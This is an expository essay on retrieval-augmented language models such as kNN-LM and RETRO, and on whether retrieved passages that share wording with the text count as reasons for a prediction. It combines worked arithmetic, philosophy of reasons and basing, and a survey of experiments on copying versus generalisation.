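# Whether retrieved texts with matching wording count as reasons for a language model's prediction

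## How does a retrieved text enter a language model's prediction?

Retrieval-augmented language models predict the next word of a text partly by looking up stored passages that resemble the text so far. An ordinary language model keeps what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as text. A retrieval-augmented model also has passages that a person can read, and the passage it finds often contains the word it then predicts, after much the same words. Separate search tools take an answer a model has already given and find passages in its training data with the same wording. Whether a passage found in either way explains the output depends first on whether and how it entered the model's calculation.

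### Predicting the next word

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In its example, the model is given "so long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The probabilities for all possible next words add up to one and form a probability distribution. To produce text, the program picks a word according to this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but most English tokens are close to whole words.

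Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a model predicts held-out text (text kept out of its training), and lower is better. It is the Nth root of the inverse of the probability that the model gives the whole test text, where N is the number of tokens. Taking the root prevents a long text from raising the perplexity merely because of its length. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same book, illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, equivalent to picking at random among three words at every step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of about 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

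### The nearest-neighbour language model

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, is the clearest case of retrieval because every step from the stored text to the final probability is explicit arithmetic. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) attached a search to an already trained language model of 247 million parameters without changing the model itself.

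The search uses a datastore, a collection of text contexts, each stored with the word that followed it. Khandelwal and colleagues built one by running the model once over WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. At every position, the network computes a vector, in this case a list of 1,024 numbers, that represents the text up to that point. They saved the vector as a key and the word that came next as its value. The datastore therefore has one pair (f(cᵢ), wᵢ) for every token of the corpus, where f is the function that turns the context cᵢ into a vector and wᵢ is the next word.

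Each entry contains a vector and the single next word, but not the passage they came from. The calculation doesn't need the passage, so anyone who wants to display it has to look it up in the corpus. Each WikiText-103 vector is computed from at least 1,536 tokens of preceding text, but the examples printed in the paper are a few sentences long at most, so readers see only the end of the text the model matched on.

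To continue a new context x, the model computes f(x) in the same way and looks for the k stored vectors closest to it. It measures closeness by squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. The neighbours are therefore the stored contexts most similar to the current text by the model's own measure. Khandelwal and colleagues set k to 1,024. To save time, their search software sorts the stored vectors into 4,096 clusters beforehand and searches only 32 of them, so it can miss nearer entries. This seems to do no harm, and Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) found in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* that the model predicts slightly better with approximate search than with exact search.

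The distances then become weights. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight e⁻ᵈ, which shrinks fast as d grows. The model adds up the weights of all the neighbours that have the same next word, and divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{(k_i, v_i) \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{1}[v_i = y]\, \exp\bigl(-d(k_i, f(x))\bigr)$$

Here 𝒩 is the set of retrieved neighbours, kᵢ is a neighbour's vector and vᵢ its stored next word. The bracketed term equals 1 if that word is y and 0 if it is any other word. The last step mixes this distribution with the one that the base model produced on its own:

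$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every word. On WikiText-103 the best value was 0.25, so a quarter of the probability comes from the neighbours and the rest from the base model. When Khandelwal and colleagues tested the model on a kind of text it had not trained on, 0.65 worked better.

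An invented example with three neighbours shows the arithmetic. The text so far is "The ferry to Skye leaves from", and the search returns these entries:

| Stored context | Next word | Distance | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats for Skye depart from | Mallaig | 1 | 0.368 | 0.576 |
| You can sail to Skye from | Mallaig | 2 | 0.135 | 0.212 |
| The ferry to Mull leaves from | Oban | 2 | 0.135 | 0.212 |

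So p_kNN is 0.788 for Mallaig and 0.212 for Oban. Suppose the base model favoured Oban, with 0.10 for Mallaig and 0.20 for Oban. At λ = 0.25 the mixture gives Mallaig 0.25 × 0.788 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.272, and Oban 0.203. The neighbours have moved Mallaig ahead of Oban. Of Mallaig's 0.272, 0.144 comes from the first neighbour, 0.053 from the second and 0.075 from the base model.

Real cases are often more lopsided. In one example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the test text concerns a New Zealand rugby team and breaks off after "Having made a significant impact on the". The correct next word is "development", to which the base model gave a probability of 0.124. All four of the neighbours shown end in "impact on the". One of them, a sentence about the same team's captain, gets 0.998 of the weight, while a sentence about another club gets 0.00012. With λ at 0.25, the final probability of "development"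 is about 0.34, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the sentence about the captain. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that the neighbour distribution typically gives a non-zero probability to just two or three tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,257.

A word that follows none of the retrieved contexts gets a neighbour probability of exactly zero. Xu and colleagues point out that a single such word in the evaluated text makes the neighbour component's perplexity infinite. The neighbour probabilities therefore have to be mixed with the base model's, which give these words some probability.

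The mixture predicted text better than the base model alone. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 18.65 to 16.12, although the datastore held only text that the base model had already trained on. Xu and colleagues, using a different vocabulary, saw a proportionally similar drop, from 21.75 to 19.17. From reading examples, Khandelwal and colleagues judged that the neighbours help most with rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. *kNNProxy* (2026) summarises later evidence that the gains are mainly on frequent tokens. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a rare context can end in a common word, as in the "development" example.

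Researchers still use the method. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) applies the same formulas with k set to 1, 16 or 1,024, and adds a temperature that divides the distances to make the weights more or less concentrated. The method's major drawback is the size of its datastore, which *MLP Memory* (2025) puts at nearly 500 gigabytes for WikiText-103, even with a small base model. The paper proposes replacing the datastore with a compact network trained to output the neighbour distribution directly. This removes the slow search but also the neighbours, so there are no longer any passages to show.

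### Reading the passage, or finding it afterwards

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, kept the index smaller by indexing chunks of 64 tokens, where the kNN-LM indexes every token. Their model, RETRO, compares chunks using vectors from BERT, an existing language network whose parameters they kept fixed. For each matching chunk, it fetches the chunk's text and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. When RETRO predicts a chunk, it can use the neighbours of the preceding chunk. A small separate network turns the retrieved text into vectors, which the main network takes in through cross-attention at several layers, with ordinary processing in between. At each position, cross-attention computes a weight for every retrieved token, forms the weighted sum of their vectors, and adds the result to the network's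 internal state. The final probability therefore has no separate term for each neighbour. One can inspect the attention weights, but they apply to vectors inside the network and can't be read as shares of a probability in the way the ferry example allows. This method lets the network do more with a passage than raise the probability of the word that followed it. Borgeaud and colleagues criticise the kNN-LM because adding probabilities at the end limits how far the model can reason about what it retrieved.

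Verbatim tracing runs in the opposite order. The model writes its answer first, and a search program then looks through the model's training data for passages identical to parts of that answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of this kind, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a later one that follows the same steps. From each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the data, drops any run that lies inside a longer one, and fetches documents that contain the rest. The search has no effect on the answer. The kNN-LM searches with the text before the predicted word, so its neighbours can continue with different words, such as Mallaig and Oban. A tracing tool searches with the answer itself, so every passage it returns matches part of the answer.

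### Same words, same meaning

"Matching" can mean two things here. A surface match is agreement in wording between two texts, from a shared word to a long identical sequence, whatever the texts mean. In *PAWS*, a collection of sentence pairs with heavily overlapping vocabulary, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) give the example of "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which contain exactly the same words but describe opposite journeys. Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning, which researchers usually estimate by the distance between the vectors that a neural network computes for two texts. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote", which share only the name but can be followed by the same titles. In the ferry example, the stored context that shares the most wording with the new text is the one about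 Mull, and it leads to the wrong port.

A network's estimate of similarity can depend on wording. Zhang and colleagues tested a BERT model that had learned to recognise paraphrases from an ordinary collection of question pairs. It scored over 90% on that collection but 33% on their pairs with high word overlap from the same source, because it tended to label any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases. Adding about 12,000 of these harder pairs to its training data raised the second score to 85%. That model was a classifier and did not simply measure distances between vectors, so the result does not carry over directly to RETRO or the kNN-LM, but it is a reason not to assume that a small distance means a shared meaning. In the kNN-LM, the vectors come from a network trained to predict next words, so two contexts are presumably close largely because similar words tend to follow them,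 which overlaps with having similar meanings but is not the same.

Often a neighbour matches in both ways. Another of Khandelwal and colleagues' test texts describes Anzac Day, when thousands of people gather at memorials in Australia, New Zealand and Turkey "to", and the next word is "honour". The base model gave that word a probability of 0.025. The search found nearly the same sentence in the training text, followed by the same word, and put 0.995 of the neighbour weight on it. Borgeaud and colleagues argue that retrieval makes a model's outputs easier to interpret, since one can look at the neighbours or change them. Even a match this close leaves open whether the neighbour is the reason for the prediction, though it seems to explain it well. The neighbour may have raised the probability of "honour". It may be good evidence that "honour" is the right word, which is a different claim.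 Or it may show only that the model had stored the string and repeated it.

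## What would make a retrieved text a reason for the prediction?

The word "reason" can mean whatever explains an event, such as a bridge collapse, the consideration a person acted on, or a consideration that justifies acting. The stored Anzac Day sentence looks like a reason for predicting "honour" in all three senses, because the model retrieved it before predicting, it closely resembles the new text, and it contains the right word. Philosophers have worked out how something can be a reason for a person's action in one sense but not another, and most of their distinctions also apply to retrieved texts.

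### Kinds of reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent took to favour the action and acted on. It adds explanatory reasons, which explain an action but need not justify it or have moved the agent. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. There is no normative reason for the killing. Othello's motivating reason is her infidelity, which never took place. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she is unfaithful.

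One consideration can play several of these roles. A tax on sugary drinks may reduce child obesity, and a government may introduce it for that purpose. But ministers may also introduce it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The argument about obesity is then just as good, but it is only part of why they acted, or no part at all. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom the entry quotes, concludes that people use a single notion of a reason to answer different questions. This view suits retrieved texts well, since one can ask each question about the same passage and get different answers.

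A normative reason can also be outweighed by a stronger one. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even when the embarrassment it would cause is a stronger reason not to. Similarly, a passage can count in favour of a continuation that is wrong.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how a person's reason explains what the person did. He took such a reason to be a pair of attitudes. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that flipping the switch will produce it. Many of his contemporaries held that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, and that causes play no part in the explanation. One of them, A. I. Melden, described a driver who raises his arm before a turn. Once we know that drivers signal this way, we understand the raised arm as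 a signal.

Davidson replied that this leaves out the main thing, which is whether the driver acted because of the reason. The driver had a reason to raise his arm, and he raised it, but he may have raised it for some other reason. A person can have a reason and act, Davidson wrote, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". He argued that a person acts because of a reason only if the reason caused the action.

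A retrieved passage can fit a prediction perfectly even when the base model had already predicted the same word without it. When a passage makes a prediction intelligible, readers tend to infer that it also shows why the model made the prediction, which is the inference that Davidson rejected.

### Believing on the basis of a reason

A prediction is in some ways closer to a belief than to an action. Epistemologists use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation separates the good reasons that help to justify a person's belief from those the person merely has. For example, a juror who has heard conclusive fingerprint evidence might correctly believe that the defendant is guilty, but only because she dislikes his face. She has good evidence,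 but her belief isn't based on it.

Most accounts of basing follow Davidson and require the reason to cause the belief. A well-known difficulty with this is the problem of deviant causal chains. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused that belief, but it isn't evidence that his leg hurts, and he doesn't believe it on that basis.

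Davidson's own example, from a 1973 essay, is more troubling. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would have been a reason to let go, and they did cause his grip to loosen, but he never chose to let go. So a reason can favour an act and cause it without being the reason for which the agent acted. To be that reason, it must also cause the act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

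Philosophers have since tried to say what makes a belief rest on a reason. Kevin McCain requires the reason to be a direct cause, which roughly means that changing the reason would change the belief even with all the other causes held fixed. This rules out Sylvia, because she causes the belief only through the pain. It also means that a conclusion at the end of a long argument doesn't rest on the first premises, though McCain can still say that it depends on them. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the believer thinks the reason supports it. On what Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, calls the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason. Causal theories remain popular, according to Blake-Turner, and their defenders have begun to appeal to dispositions too.

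Any test that removes a possible cause to see whether the effect remains can mislead when another cause is sufficient by itself. The Stanford entry describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle that could hold it up alone. The table still stands if someone removes only the middle leg or only the four corner legs. Similarly, when a person has two sufficient reasons for a belief, the belief is based on both, though it would survive the loss of either one. The same problem arises with datastores, because the same sentence often occurs many times in a large collection of text.

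Some philosophers doubt that the basis for a belief has to be an actual cause of it. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who works out a sound but complicated proof that his client is innocent of a murder. The crime is so gruesome that the proof alone can't overcome the lawyer's wish to see the culprit caught, and he believes in his client's innocence only because of his faith in fortune-telling cards. Lehrer thought that the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing if the cards alone fixed the belief. Goldman's view seems to fit retrieved texts better, because anyone who asks why a model predicted a word wants to know what led to the prediction, however good the other evidence in the datastore was.

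### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who try to explain language models draw a similar distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the prediction. A separate program trained to imitate human explanations may produce very plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful. They consider this dangerous in high-stakes decisions. A judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believe that the explanation shows why the model made the prediction.

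Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical tool whose explanations are useful but unfaithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who use the tool make better decisions, because they trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible. But the highlighted words played no special part in any prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their success in using it can measure faithfulness. Comparing an explanation with the correct answer doesn't help either, because a method should also be able to explain the model's mistakes.

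One test they describe is erasure, in which the experimenter deletes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. They don't expect any explanation to pass such tests in every case, since every explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

In both vocabularies, an explanation can make sense of an outcome without showing why it happened. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is like a good reason that somebody had but didn't act on, or like Melden's account of the driver.

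A plausible explanation may not justify the model's answer. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution (2020)* adds that it can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. A normative reason justifies the answer but need not convince anyone. A page of chemistry may establish an answer even if readers can't follow it, and a well-written falsehood may convince them of the opposite. A faithful explanation may not justify the answer either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness (2023)* quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing faithfulness with "ground-truth argumentation", meaning a sound argument for the right answer. Whether the argument is sound does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

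Motivating reasons have no clear counterpart in a language model either. We can distinguish what Othello thought counted in favor of his act from the fact about him that explains it. Jacovi and Goldberg write about a model's "reasoning process" but find no standard definition of one. We can describe the kNN-LM's calculation, but it isn't obvious where we would draw the distinction we drew for Othello.

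Faithfulness is a property of explanations, and an explanation is a claim about the model. The claim that the model predicted "Mallaig" because of a stored sentence about ferries can be faithful or unfaithful, but the sentence itself can't, because it isn't about the model.

### Contribution, dependence and support

That further claim needs testing, and so does the claim that the sentence justifies the word. From here on, three tests do this work.

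Contribution is the share of a word's predicted probability that the model's calculation assigns to a retrieved text. It shows whether the text took part in producing the prediction, as Davidson's "because" requires. Dependence is how much the prediction would change if someone removed or altered the text. McCain's interventions, the dispositional account and erasure all concern dependence. Support is the degree to which the text's content makes the predicted continuation correct, or likely to be correct. It corresponds to the normative reason and can be partial, as with the funny joke.

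For the kNN-LM, contribution and the removal form of dependence have simple formulas:

$$C_i(y) = \frac{\lambda\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[v_i = y]}{p(y \mid x)} \qquad\qquad D_i(y) = p(y \mid x) - p_{-i}(y \mid x)$$

Here wᵢ is neighbour i's share of the total weight, as in the last column of the ferry table, and p₋ᵢ is the probability after someone deletes that entry and runs the search again. Support has no such formula, because it depends on what the text means and on the facts.

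In the ferry example, the nearest sentence ("Boats for Skye depart from") supplies 0.144 of Mallaig's 0.272, a contribution of 53%. Now delete it, and suppose that the datastore holds nothing else close enough to take its place. The remaining two neighbours split the weight equally, Mallaig falls to 0.200, and Oban overtakes it with 0.275. So the sentence was decisive. But the probability fell by only 0.072, half of what the sentence had supplied, because the model rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Contribution and dependence give different numbers even when both are high, and they can separate completely:

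- **Contribution without dependence.** A datastore holds the sentence "The ferry to Skye leaves from Mallaig" twice, and the search returns a single neighbour. The copy it returns supplies the whole of the neighbour probability. Delete that copy and the search returns the other one, at the same distance and with the same next word, so the prediction stays exactly the same. This is the table with the spare leg.
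- **Dependence without contribution.** In the original example, the sentence about Mull has "Oban" as its next word and therefore contributes nothing to Mallaig. If someone deletes it, Mallaig rises from 0.272 to 0.325. The probability of Mallaig depends on a text that was pulling the other way.
- **Support without contribution or dependence.** The datastore also contains a harbour notice: "All Skye sailings now use the pier at Mallaig." Its wording is so unlike the new text that the search never returns it. It is excellent evidence for the predicted word and had no part in the prediction.
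- **Contribution and dependence without support.** The search returns "The train to Glasgow leaves from Mallaig", which raises the probability of Mallaig, and deleting it lowers that probability again. But where a train to Glasgow starts has no bearing on where a ferry to Skye does.

A text can pass all three tests and still resemble the climber's thought. Suppose the datastore holds just one copy of "The ferry to Skye leaves from Mallaig", which contributes most of the probability, makes a large difference when deleted, and is true. Now someone changes it to "The ferry to Skye no longer leaves from Mallaig". If the sentence's vector hardly changes, the altered sentence still raises the probability of "Mallaig", even though it is now evidence against that answer. The original sentence then raised the probability because of its wording, and it was good evidence only by coincidence. Deleting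 the sentence would not have revealed this, so the definition of dependence includes altering a text as well as removing it. The most informative alterations change what the text says while keeping most of its words.

### Whether a model can have reasons at all

Some philosophers would object that a language model's predictions have causes but no reasons, so it makes no sense to ask whether a text is the model's reason for a prediction.

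Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, which is mainly about moral responsibility, argues that reasons do not guide a model in producing its outputs, even though people can judge those outputs correct or incorrect. Similarly, a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but nobody would call it mistaken, because the reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same holds for a model that has learned statistical regularities in text. He includes models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick the most common answer, since they select by frequency or score and do not recognise reasons as reasons. Sambrotta (2026) likewise denies that current models genuinely understand, in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, which discusses his own earlier article.

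Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the basing relation directly to language models and argues from experiments. A model chose settings for compilers (programs that turn source code into machine code) and explained its choices. Only 41% of the explanations matched the measurements, but about 72% of the choices succeeded. When the model tuned the training of neural networks, 90% of its explanations matched but only 60% of its choices succeeded. Chacón Sartori infers that the model's actions aren't based on its explanations.

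The results don't establish that the model's choices were independent of its explanations. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training, chose a standard remedy for instability, and made things worse. A doctor who treats the right disease with a drug that fails has still acted on the diagnosis. In another case, the model recommended a change to reduce one kind of delay, and the program ran faster for a different reason. The model may still have chosen the change because of its false explanation. The experiments show that good explanations and good results don't always occur together, but they covered only two domains and one model architecture, as the paper acknowledges. Finding out whether a choice rested on the explanation would require a dependence test, in which someone alters the explanation and checks whether the choice changes.

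On the other side, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of philosophical accounts of belief and desire allow language agents to have both. Language agents are systems built around a language model that keep records such as plans and memories in English, so the conclusion does not cover a bare next-word predictor. It also allows that some philosophers think beliefs require an inner organisation like a human being's. Goldstein and Levinstein answer several sceptical arguments, including the argument that a system whose only input is text can't understand anything about the world, but they find the evidence that models have dispositions to act "not decisive". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) also criticises arguments meant to debunk the idea that models have minds. If Millière's survey (2026) is right that these disputes stem from deep disagreements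 about the nature of language and cognition, no experiment with a datastore will settle them.

Much of the question about retrieved texts can be answered without settling whether language models have beliefs. We can ask for the reason a bridge collapsed without thinking that the bridge had beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mention this broad use, in which anything that features in the explanation of anything is an explanatory reason. *Explaining Reasons* goes further and treats it as the basic meaning of the word. On that analysis, a reason is an explanation of why something is so, and a normative reason for acting explains why the action would be good in some way. A retrieved text can then be a reason why the model made a prediction, and a reason to accept that prediction, without the model believing anything.

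A retrieved text can support a prediction even if the model's words have no literal meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the words have none because the model lacks the necessary intentions, but that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. For support, it is enough that "Mallaig", as a reader understands it, is the right port.

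The broad use of "reason" is arguably too permissive, because it also counts the power supply as a reason for the prediction. The three tests are more selective. The power supply does not appear in the formula for predicting Mallaig rather than Oban, and it is not evidence for either port.

A text that passes these tests may also be a basis for the prediction, depending on the theory of basing. The dispositional account is close to a dependence test, and a kNN-LM could meet a version of it that leaves out beliefs. On the doxastic account, which Bondy lists as a main rival to the causal one, the reason must seem good to the believer. The kNN-LM fails that condition because its formula uses distances and has no term for the quality of evidence. Moore (2023) argues that basing holds between mental states and can't be a process in the brain. If brain processes don't qualify, a nearest-neighbour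 search presumably doesn't either. Someone who agrees with Moore or Keshet can still accept all the measurements of contribution and dependence and all the judgements of support, and object only to calling the text the model's own reason.

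## How much of the benefit of retrieval comes from matching wording?

Contribution, dependence and support concern one passage and one prediction, but most experiments on retrieval measure how much of the improvement across a whole test set depends on stored text that repeats the test text's wording. For the kNN-LM, a large part of the improvement depends on such text on Wikipedia articles, but only a small part does on novels. For RETRO, nearly all of the improvement is on words that the retrieved passages also contain. Researchers disagree about whether these results mean that the models merely copy.

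### Taking the matching passages out

In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022), Drozdov, Wang and colleagues rebuilt a kNN-LM's datastore without the sequences of eight or more words that also appeared in the evaluation data. They did this for WikiText-103 and for PG-19, a collection of books from Project Gutenberg. For PG-19, they trained a new base model of the same design on a sample of 2,000 books, about 150 million tokens.

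| Evaluation text | Base model | kNN-LM | kNN-LM after filtering | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, test | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 | 76% |
| WikiText-103, validation | 17.96 | 16.06 | 17.28 | 64% |
| PG-19, test | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 | 15% |
| PG-19, validation | 60.83 | 52.49 | 53.34 | 10% |

On the Wikipedia test text, retrieval improved perplexity by 2.53 points, and filtering removed 1.93 of them, about three quarters. On the books, filtering removed only 1.04 of 7.02 points. The shares are somewhat lower on the validation text, a second held-out sample that researchers use to choose settings, so "three quarters" is a rough figure even for Wikipedia.

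The difference between the two collections probably reflects how much duplicate text each contains. Drozdov and colleagues point out that WikiText-103 contains a lot of it, whereas books seldom share long sequences with one another. Filtering the books therefore removes little, and most of the benefit must have another source. The printed examples suggest that neighbours help because sentences of a similar kind tend to end in the same word. In *Walking*, Thoreau writes that he floated down the Rhine's "historic stream", where "stream" is the word to be predicted. The 42nd neighbour, from a Canadian book of 1880, describes two small boats making their way up "the majestic stream". It shares almost nothing with Thoreau's sentence except that word, and it doesn't mention the Rhine.

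The filter isolates the effect of wording only roughly. Around each match, it also drops the tokens in a 200-token window, about a paragraph, which can include sentences that discuss the same subject in different words. If some of the lost benefit came from those sentences, the experiment overstates the role of wording. But the filter leaves every match of up to seven words in place. In the rugby example, the longest sequence that the test text shares with the decisive neighbour, as printed, is the six words "the first New Zealand team to", so that neighbour might well have survived. A smaller datastore also helps less regardless of which entries were removed, since Khandelwal and colleagues found that the benefit grows with the number of entries. Removing the same number of entries at random would show how much this matters.

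Drozdov and colleagues also tried to compare wording with meaning directly. They sorted the predictions into 20 equal groups by the distance between the model's vectors for the context and its top neighbour, and found that retrieval helped most where the two were closest. They found much the same pattern when they sorted the predictions by TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. When they used closeness to choose a different λ for each prediction, the vectors gave a test perplexity of 15.50 and the word counts 15.54. Texts that are close by one measure are usually close by the other, so it is hard to tell from these results whether retrieval helps because the wording is similar or because the meaning is.

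### Simpler ways of storing word sequences

If the kNN-LM only looked up repeated phrases, a simpler method of storing phrases should do nearly as well. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this with an n-gram model, which counts which words followed each short sequence in the training text and predicts from those counts. Mixing the n-gram model with the base model improved validation perplexity by 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the kNN-LM.

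They also trained a copy of the base network without dropout, which discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. This copy eventually predicted every word of its training text perfectly. It did much worse than the base model on new text, with a perplexity of 28.59 against 17.96, and mixing the two improved the base model's perplexity by just 0.1.

Another of their results supports the same conclusion. While making a prediction, a network computes several vectors for each context, and any of them can be used for the search. Validation perplexity ranged from 16.06 to 17.14 depending on which vector was used, although the datastore covered the same text each time. The benefit therefore depends on how well the search ranks the stored contexts, as in the rugby example, and not only on which phrases they contain.

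Xu and colleagues tested another explanation, that the neighbours help only because averaging any two models tends to help. They found that the kNN-LM's improvement was separate from the gain from averaging the base model with another one.

The Anzac Day example shows how these findings and the filtering result on Wikipedia can both hold, though they seem to conflict. The test passage and its neighbour share an unbroken run of 37 words, but just before the answer the test text has "as well as Turkey, to" and the stored text has "and indeed in Turkey, to". An n-gram model that matches the words immediately before the answer finds only "Turkey, to" in common, while the kNN-LM's vector is computed from the whole passage. A near-duplicate can therefore help the kNN-LM a lot while barely helping an n-gram model. The filtering experiment estimates how much of the benefit comes from near-duplicates,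 and the n-gram comparison shows that using them takes more than matching the last few words.

The 0.2 figure may also understate what exact matching can do. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an n-gram model with no limit on match length, built over far more text than WikiText-103, and reports strong results from mixing it with large neural models.

### Sorting words by how much they overlap

Borgeaud and colleagues tested whether RETRO does more than copy from the passages it retrieves. They cut the evaluation text into chunks of up to 64 tokens, found each chunk's ten nearest neighbours in the training data, and measured the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. On chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with any neighbour, RETRO still predicted better than a similar model without retrieval.

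The RETRO team took this as a sign that the model had a "non trivial" ability to generalise from the retrieved text, and concluded that only a modest fraction of the gains came from test text that had leaked into the training data. RETRO also improved predictions for Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised months after the team collected its database. The team had removed new articles that strongly overlapped with the training data.

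Results from Borgeaud and colleagues also show how much overlap can matter. On WikiText-103, a model without retrieval had a perplexity of 22.96. Retrieval from Wikipedia lowered it to 18.97, and retrieval from the full database of 1.8 trillion tokens to 3.92. They attribute this very low figure partly to copies of the test articles that their duplicate removal had missed.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, thought that chunks were too coarse a unit. A chunk whose longest shared run is eight tokens can contain many shorter runs, and the whole improvement might fall on those. They rebuilt RETRO at about 425 million parameters, trained it on open data, and sorted individual tokens into buckets. A token belongs to bucket n if the longest run that ends with it and also occurs in a retrieved passage is n tokens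 long:

$$\Phi(n) = \{x_i : n \text{ is the largest number for which } x_{i-n+1} \ldots x_i \text{ occurs in a retrieved passage}\}$$

Suppose the retrieved passage is "The ferry to Mull leaves from Oban" and the text is "The ferry to Skye leaves from Mallaig". If we count whole words, "The", "ferry" and "to" go into buckets 1, 2 and 3. "Skye" goes into bucket 0 because the passage doesn't contain it. The count then restarts, so "leaves" goes into bucket 1 and "from" into bucket 2. "Mallaig" goes into bucket 0.

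Norlund and colleagues measured loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. On web text, retrieval lowered the loss from 3.05 to 2.83, so perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, fell from about 21 to 17. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% over all the text, by 42% on computer code, and by 3% on Wikipedia.

The loss fell steeply as the shared run grew, and at five tokens it was 6% of the loss for tokens with no overlap. If the loss without overlap were 3, the correct token would typically get a probability of 5%, and at 6% of that loss it would get about 84%. Norlund and colleagues then switched retrieval off and compared each token's loss with and without it. Retrieval helped on balance in every bucket from 1 upwards, and from bucket 3 upwards it made almost no token harder to predict. In bucket 0, it helped with some tokens and hurt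 with others, and was slightly harmful overall. The researchers concluded that the gains come "almost exclusively" from copying.

This undermines Borgeaud and colleagues' argument, because a limit of eight shared tokens per chunk leaves plenty of room for copying. But the way the buckets work also favours the conclusion. A token can reach a high bucket only if the text continues as the retrieved passage does, so the high buckets contain only cases in which copying would have worked. Suppose the model copies "Oban" after "leaves from" and the right word is "Mallaig". The failure counts towards bucket 0, because that is where "Mallaig" belongs. The slight harm in bucket 0 may therefore come partly from copying at the wrong moment.

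Another problem with the 6% figure is that the last word of a familiar phrase is often easy to guess without retrieval. The comparison with retrieval switched off avoids that problem but still uses the same buckets. Bucket 0 also includes every token in the first chunk of a text. These tokens have no neighbours, so retrieval could not have helped with them.

Norlund and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their dataset was about 2.5% as large as the original. Their model without retrieval was the same network with the retrieval layers removed after training, although Borgeaud and colleagues had found that such a network does about as well as one trained without retrieval. The data also contained many duplicates long enough to match a stored chunk and continue into the next one.

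### Searching by words instead of vectors

RETRO chooses its neighbours by comparing vectors meant to capture meaning. If the benefit comes from shared wording, choosing neighbours by wording should work better. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a RETRO model of about 630 million parameters.

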